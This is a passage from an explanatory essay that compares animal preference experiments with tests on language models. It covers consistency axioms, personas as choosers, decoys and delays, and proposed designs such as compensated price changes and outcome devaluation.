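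Unlike animals, language models learn from text about human preferences, so a model could produce a sensible ranking by predicting what a person would answer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, reports that models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer and elephants to cockroaches, as most people would. A preference learned from text could still be real, since animals get theirs from evolution and learning. The question is whether the ranking affects anything the model does besides answering questions about rankings. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about two invented currencies of equal value and added that people tended to prefer one of them, to see whether the models would adopt a preference that nothing about the currencies justified.

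It is unclear what is choosing when a language model answers. It could be the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training and shared by all its conversations. It could also be a single conversation, or the persona, the character that the model adopts in its answers. If each conversation contains only one question, no conversation can contain inconsistent choices, just as no worm could choose inconsistently on a single budget line. Any consistency that researchers find is then across many conversations, which have more in common than different worms do because they run on identical weights.

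If the chooser is a persona, different personas can give conflicting answers without any chooser being inconsistent. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each set of questions and testing consistency within it. But he cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP, so fixing a role may not produce a consistent chooser. An average over a model's many conversations is also harder to treat as one chooser's preference than an ant colony's choice of nest. A colony can have a preference that no single ant has, but it acts on that preference by moving into one nest, while a model's conversations usually share no such action.

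### Animal designs that could carry over

Experiments on models have some advantages over those on animals. Researchers can restore the same starting conditions for every question, which they cannot do with a rat that has spent months in a chamber. They can also run tests with many goods and hundreds of crossing budget lines. Random choosers would almost certainly fail such tests, although some fixed rules would still pass. Researchers can also ask a model about its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely it thinks various possibilities are, then infer its preferences from its decisions. This addresses the problem of Tony's pizza, provided that the model uses the probabilities it states when it decides.

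The table shows how some animal designs compare with experiments on models.

| Animal design | Use with language models | Closer equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing budget lines | Dividing imaginary budgets, in the 2023 study that Andrews reviews | A limited number of searches or steps, divided between real tasks |
| Swapping levers | Reversing the options, by Chawla and colleagues and others | Already close |
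| Adding a decoy | A portfolio worse than both others, by Buchanan and Foster | A decoy worse than only one option |
| Delaying rewards | Sums of money at stated delays, by Mazeika and colleagues | Delays that the model must work through |
| Working for rewards | Writing for promised outcomes, by Zhou and Ackerman | Outcomes that the experimenters deliver |

A compensated price change would be a useful next step. Suppose a model has 60 steps to divide between two kinds of task. The experimenters double the number of steps that one task requires and raise the allowance just enough for the model to complete its original mix of tasks. Doing more of the task that now takes more steps would violate the weak axiom. The experimenters should also change the order of the tasks and include an option to stop, to rule out simple rules as an explanation for the model's choices.

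Outcome devaluation experiments are harder to adapt to language models. Rats combined what they had learned about a lever with a later change in the value of the food. A model can combine two sentences in a prompt through reading comprehension, so the same result would be weaker evidence of a preference. In a better test, researchers would train the model to learn which action leads to which outcome, tell it in a new conversation that one outcome has become harmful, and observe which action it chooses before it sees any results.

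Experimenters can also create a preference of known strength in a language model. Buchanan and Foster trained a Llama model to choose portfolios with a specified attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. They could test whether a model trained to avoid risk also gives more cautious financial advice or works harder on less risky plans. If the training affected only portfolio choices, the model would have learned a narrow response to one kind of question, as an animal might learn a rule for a single apparatus.
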